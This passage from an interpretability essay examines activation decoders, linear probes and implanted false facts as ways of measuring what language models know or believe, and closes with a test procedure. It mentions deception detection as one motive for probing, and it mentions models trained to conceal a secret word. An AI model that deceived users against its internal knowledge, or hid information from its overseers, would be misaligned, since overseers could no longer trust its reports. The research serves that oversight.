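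They also trained a model to reconstruct the original prompt from the layer 15 vectors, and had Llama answer the question from the reconstruction. On most relations, this worked about as well as the trained decoder. So a decoder could succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate what the two models had learned, they invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the examined model on their biographies. In the first version of the data, the attributes suited the names, so people with names typical of a country came from that country. The second version shuffled the attributes, and the third used made-up names and attributes. The trained decoder named the right country in 72% of cases in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. With the shuffled data, its answers matched the original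 attributes better than the shuffled ones the examined model had learned. It was inferring the answers from the names, much as the hypothetical probe above inferred its answers from the industry.

Finally, they trained the decoder on invented people about whom the examined model had learned nothing. A decoder that reported only what the vectors contain should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and the decoder had learned them, but the answers must still have come from the decoder.

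This error is easy to make with the vector at a subject token. The vector identifies the subject and the researcher's question supplies the relation, so the decoder can recall the fact from its own weights. Given the vector for "Beats Music" and a question about its owner, the decoder can answer "Apple" even if the examined model hasn't encoded that attribute at the name, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that it has. Using a copy of the examined model as the decoder doesn't solve this, because the copy has the same facts in its weights and can recall the owner at its own final token after processing the question.

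### Replies and newer decoders

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied to this criticism with decoders trained on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around a vector. They trained each examined model on their own version of the shuffled data, with 100 invented people. The decoder, which had never learned about these people, received the vectors from "My name is" followed by a name, and then a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

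For the three open models, the decoder was right in about 14% of cases, compared with about 5% for a decoder without this training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right in 35% of cases. Since the answers couldn't have come from the decoder itself and the prompt included no request for an attribute, this suggests that the examined models had computed some of the attributes while processing the name.

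It is hard to say how many factual attributes a probe can read at the subject token. Karvonen and colleagues could not train a linear probe for comparison, because many attribute values belonged to only three to five people. On a related dataset with fewer values, Li and colleagues' linear probe averaged about 25%. The examined models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, so they may not have encoded the facts very firmly.

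Later work confirms that decoders can recover nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this, and others to the decoder's own ability as a language model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that better training data made the answers more specific and reduced invented details, but the decoders still frequently make things up.

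As one remedy, they recommend asking the same question several times. They tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but this left fewer than a fifth of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also studied secret words and got the most reliable results by having the decoder score a list of possible answers.

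Agreement among the decoder's answers helps with secret words because the decoder can't know them in advance. It would not help with Beats Music, because the decoder could answer "Apple" ten times out of ten from its own knowledge, so high confidence does not show which model the answer came from.

Another approach is to check descriptions against the vector itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a vector and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. This should discourage descriptions unrelated to the vector. But the second model has also learned facts about the world, so it may be able to rebuild most of the vector from the words "Beats Music" alone. Adding "owned by Apple" might then make little difference to the result, whether or not the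 original vector encoded the owner.

Such decoders can also favour particular words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to the difference between a model's vectors before and after further training. In principle, this removes much of what the two versions share, including the identity of the name. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was not the correct word.

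A decoder may also fail to report an attribute that is present in the vector. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in a vector from a decoder's ability to put it into words, and describes decoders with blind spots for particular concepts. If a decoder can't name the owner of Beats Music, a linear probe on the same vector might still find it.

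## What computing answers on demand means for measuring beliefs

Much of the work on probing language models aims to find out what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give detecting deception as one motive. If a model's output conflicts with its internal record of what is true, the model may be deceiving the user. This method works only if the record exists when the researcher reads it. A model that computes an answer only when asked may have no such record beforehand.

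### Three meanings of "stored belief"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has ties on his mind. His belief is occurrent when the thought occurs to him. The rest of the time it is dispositional, meaning roughly that he would make the same judgement if the subject came up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that beliefs typically guide action, in that people tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true.

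For a language model, "it believes that Apple owns Beats Music" can mean any of the following:

- The weights dispose the model to answer "Apple" when a prompt asks for the owner. This is true of the model even while it is processing a soup recipe.
- A vector in the current run represents Apple as the owner.
- Such a vector affects what the model writes in the current run.

Asking the model tests the disposition. Probing tests for an active representation, and showing that the model uses that representation takes an intervention. While the model processes the recipe, it has the disposition but presumably no active representation of who owns Beats Music. It can also have a representation without using it, for instance if early MLPs at "Music" add "Apple" and nothing in the rest of the text depends on the owner.

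Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is enough for belief. Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in being disposed to act and react as if it were true, whatever the inner mechanism. Representationalists also require a representation in the mind that plays the right role, and many think of dispositional belief as a representation stored in memory until it is retrieved. A model's weights fit this description only loosely. They contain what the model needs to produce "Apple" from a name and a question, but perhaps no representation of the whole fact. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early although no part of its code states this as a rule.

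Herrmann and Levinstein look for representations because a model's behaviour is limited evidence and its internal vectors are fully accessible. They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, all of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what a researcher decodes is mostly true for statements about which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: rephrasing a statement does not change the decoded belief, and negating it reverses the belief.
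- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

These criteria are meant for a model's internal representation of whether a complete statement is true or false. The name "Beats Music" is not a statement, so a researcher can only use an attribute probe there, such as one that reads the owner. A truth probe therefore always reads a result that the model computes after it has processed a statement, while an attribute probe can detect an association that the model retrieved before any question.

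### The argument that a probe can miss a belief

The case against relying on a probe at a name can be set out as four premises:

1. The vectors at a name cannot depend on a question that comes after it.
2. For some facts, those vectors do not contain the attribute in a form that the probe can read.
3. When a later question or task calls for such a fact, the model produces the attribute and acts on it.
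4. A standing disposition to do this is a belief, or close enough to one to matter for the purpose of the measurement.

If all four are true, the probe can find nothing even though the model has a belief it would act on.

The causal mask guarantees the first premise. The second is easier to satisfy than it may look, because it holds whether an attribute is absent or present but hidden. There is good evidence for it in this form. For example, GPT-J could name chief executives that Hernandez and colleagues could rarely read from the company's name. It is harder to tell whether an attribute is ever truly absent. The best evidence is Gemma's recall of invented film facts in the weight-grafting experiments, which don't show how common absence is among facts from pretraining. Selection on demand doesn't support the second premise, because it could happen even if every attribute were readable at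 the name.

Asking the model a question is an easy way to test the third premise, but answering is a narrow form of action. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help an honest speaker, although the two behave differently. A thorough test would therefore include tasks in which the model needs the fact but isn't asked for it.

The fourth premise is philosophical, and dispositionalists would accept it. Herrmann and Levinstein require an internal representation, so a disposition alone would not meet their criteria. But if the model represents the owner at the final token and uses it there, they could say that the belief-like representation exists and that the probe read too early a token. Which description is right matters little for predicting what the model will do.

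Enrichment limits how often the problem arises. Many attributes are readable at the name before any question, and for those a probe's failure is informative. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that GPT-J does or does not know a certain fact, and the linear map of Hernandez and colleagues fails to name the correct answer. Let $f$ be the share of known facts that the map recovers. If the map never names the correct answer for a fact the model does not know, then

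$$P(\text{known} \mid \text{map fails}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-f)}{0.5\,(1-f) + 0.5} = \frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

For the capitals of countries, $f$ is 0.88, and the probe's failure is strong evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, lowering the probability that it does from 50% to 11%. For chief executives, $f$ is 0.06, and the same failure is almost worthless as evidence because it only lowers the probability to 48%.

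To calculate $f$, a researcher needs facts that the model demonstrably knows. Such facts are hard to find for some of the beliefs people would most like to measure. Herrmann and Levinstein mention whether humans have free will and whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Neither question has an agreed answer, so researchers can't use them to test a probe's accuracy. They would have to assume that a probe tested on settled facts works equally well on these questions.

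### Asking a question and probing afterwards

An obvious remedy is to append a question to the text and probe the tokens that follow the name. The probe can find the answer whether an attention head extracts it from the name or an MLP recalls it at the final token. Appending a question also leaves the earlier computation unchanged, so a researcher can save the text's keys and values, append "Who owns Beats Music?", read the new vectors, discard them and ask another question from the same starting point.

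In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) give an early example of how much a probe's position can matter. They gave four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters a false statement followed by an incomplete sentence about the same fact, such as "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". A model could continue with "Microsoft", from the context, or with "Amazon", which it had learned in training. They trained linear probes to predict which source the model would use, and tested them on types of relation that were not in the probes' training data. They balanced the two outcomes, so guessing would be right half the time.

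The probes did best at the last token of the relation in the second, incomplete sentence, where the model is about to answer. Their accuracy there reached 87% in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 50% at the first token of the prompt, which served as a control. The probes also did better than chance at the false answer in the first sentence ("Microsoft" in this example), before the second sentence had begun.

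That early success does not show that the model had already chosen its source, because a probe could succeed by detecting how familiar the subject is. Subjects for which the models used their stored knowledge were more frequent in a large training corpus than those for which they followed the context. The control at the first token does not rule this out, because the first token of a name often doesn't identify the subject. Accuracy was also somewhat unstable, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points across random subsets of the data. Tighidet and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and leave other word orders to future work.

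The same study shows a drawback of appending text. The models followed the false statement in most cases, so text before a question can change the model's answer. The wording of the question may have subtler effects. A question that mentions Apple introduces the concept the probe is supposed to find, and "Which technology company owns Beats Music?" narrows the possible answers.

Probes can also be sensitive to wording. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that classified simple statements with over 80% accuracy on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences. Such a probe is partly detecting features of the sentence instead of the model's judgement of its content.

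Even a well-worded question reveals only what the model computes in response to it. Suppose a model has just recommended Beats Music to someone who wants to avoid Apple products. If a researcher then appends a question about who owns Beats Music and a probe finds "Apple", this shows that the model can retrieve the fact. It does not show whether any vector represented the owner while the model was writing the recommendation, or whether the model ignored this information. To find out, the researcher has to examine the original run.

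### Knowledge that does not appear in answers

Probing after a question can also reveal knowledge that the model's answers do not. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared probing with the models' answers in versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

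They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$. Given a method $S$ for scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

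Some of the scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. The internal method is a linear probe that reads the model's vector after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained the probe on other questions about the same relations, mostly ones the model could answer.

One of the questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

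| Method of scoring an answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating it | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether it is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe measured more knowledge than any external method for every model and relation, by 40% on average. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Some of these successes could be luck where there were few incorrect answers. With four incorrect answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a given correct answer above all of them one time in five.

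These results do not show that the model's vectors contained the answer before the researchers supplied it. Once "Volvo Buses" is in the text, the model can retrieve information about that company, perhaps including the B58, and compare it with the question. As with the reversal curse, the fact may be easier to retrieve from the maker than from the product. The probe would then measure the model's ability to recognize the answer, which is a different disposition from the ability to recall it.

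The gap also depends on how the model is questioned. For every model and relation tested, asking whether an answer was correct revealed more knowledge than measuring the model's probability of generating it. Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing of each question to save compute, so other phrasings might have narrowed the gap further.

In terms of the three meanings of belief, the model has an active representation of which answer is correct but makes little use of it when answering. When the researchers used that representation to choose the sampled answer with the highest probe score, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

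### Beliefs that researchers implant

It is easier to study beliefs whose origin is known. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and tested how far the model treated each one as genuine knowledge. Some were plausible, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another league. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

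- a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that presents the false fact as convincingly as possible;
- AlphaEdit, a method that edits selected weights, as ROME does;
- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking about it directly, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and having another model argue against that fact over four turns.

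Both the prompt and the synthetic documents changed the model's behaviour in indirectly related tasks, though absurd facts often had less effect. AlphaEdit mostly failed to change behaviour in these tasks. Under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the false fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it unless the fact was absurd. In a test on Qwen3-32B, more reasoning before the answer did not consistently weaken beliefs implanted through documents.

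Slocum and colleagues then used truth probes to compare the internal representations. They trained the probes on the final token's vector in layer 35, using 200 general-knowledge questions with correct and incorrect answers. They then applied the probes to questions about the implanted facts, with either the true or the false answer appended. For both the prompt and the documents, the probes mostly classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false, again except for the most absurd facts.

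The prompted model's weights had not changed, and it often dropped the claim when challenged, yet the probes classified the claim as true. They were detecting how the model represented the claim in that context. A probe reading taken after a question can therefore reflect what the model was told in the text to assume, even if the model tends to treat the claim as false in other contexts.

A stricter test looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods implanted through documents, but missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then.

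A probe's ability to identify a false fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and one of the probes seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement appeared. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts to control for such differences, but they acknowledge that some may remain.

A model's dispositions can also conflict. After training on the false law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a similar conflict in people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as though they thought otherwise. He argues that their occurrent judgement differs from their dispositional belief. In the gravity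 example, a probe used after either prompt could be accurate about that response but misleading about the model's belief as a whole.

### A test procedure for one fact

These problems suggest a way to test whether a model believes a single fact, such as that Apple owns Beats Music. The researcher also needs other companies whose owners the model can name, to measure how often the probe works, because a result for one company is weak evidence without that rate.

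1. **Check the behaviour.** Ask for the owner in several wordings, with and without a list of options, and sample many answers. Ask separately whether "Apple" is correct. Add tasks that depend on the owner without asking for it, such as choosing a music service for someone who avoids Apple products. If the model never says "Apple", it may still recognise the answer, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

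2. **Sweep over positions and layers.** Train the probes on other companies and apply them to every token of the name and every layer, in texts that do not raise the question of ownership. Continue through the tokens after the name. Choose the best layer using other companies, because trying many readings on one fact makes a false alarm likely. With two tokens and 28 layers there are 56 readings. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing "Apple", the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{56}$, or 94%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be high.

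3. **Put the question last and then first.** Compare "Beats Music is owned by" with "Who owns Beats Music?", using the same model and the same type of probe. Check on known companies that the probe works in both formats. The table shows the most natural interpretation of each result, assuming that the model answers correctly.

| Owner readable at the name, question last | Owner readable at the name, question first | Owner readable at the final token, question last | Interpretation |
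|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model retrieves the owner when it reads the name |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model can retrieve the owner at the name if the question has already asked for it |
| No | No | Yes | The model retrieves the owner after the name, or encodes it at the name in a form the probe misses |
| No | No | No | The probe is not suitable for this fact |

4. **Run controls.** Replace the question with one about where the company was founded, which shows whether the probe responds to any question about Beats Music. Test the probe on exceptions, such as electronics brands that Apple does not own, and if possible on a version of the model that never learned the fact.

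5. **Intervene.** Change the vector at the name along the probe's direction for the owner, and check that the answer about the owner changes while answers about the founders and the industry stay the same. Do the same at the final token. Then repeat the intervention during one of the tasks from the first step that does not mention ownership. If the recommendation changes, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, this is evidence that the model was using its representation of the owner in that task.

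6. **State what a null result covers.** Suppose the probes recovered the owner for 80% of the new companies whose owners the model could name, but found nothing for Beats Music at either token of the name, in any layer, in 20 texts that did not ask about ownership. (These figures are invented.) The result then applies to linear representations at those tokens in texts of that kind. The owner could still be present in a nonlinear form, or be readable at the name when a question comes first. The result also says nothing about the model's disposition to answer "Apple", which only the behavioural check tests. And since these probes miss one known owner in five, the owner of Beats Music could be one of those.
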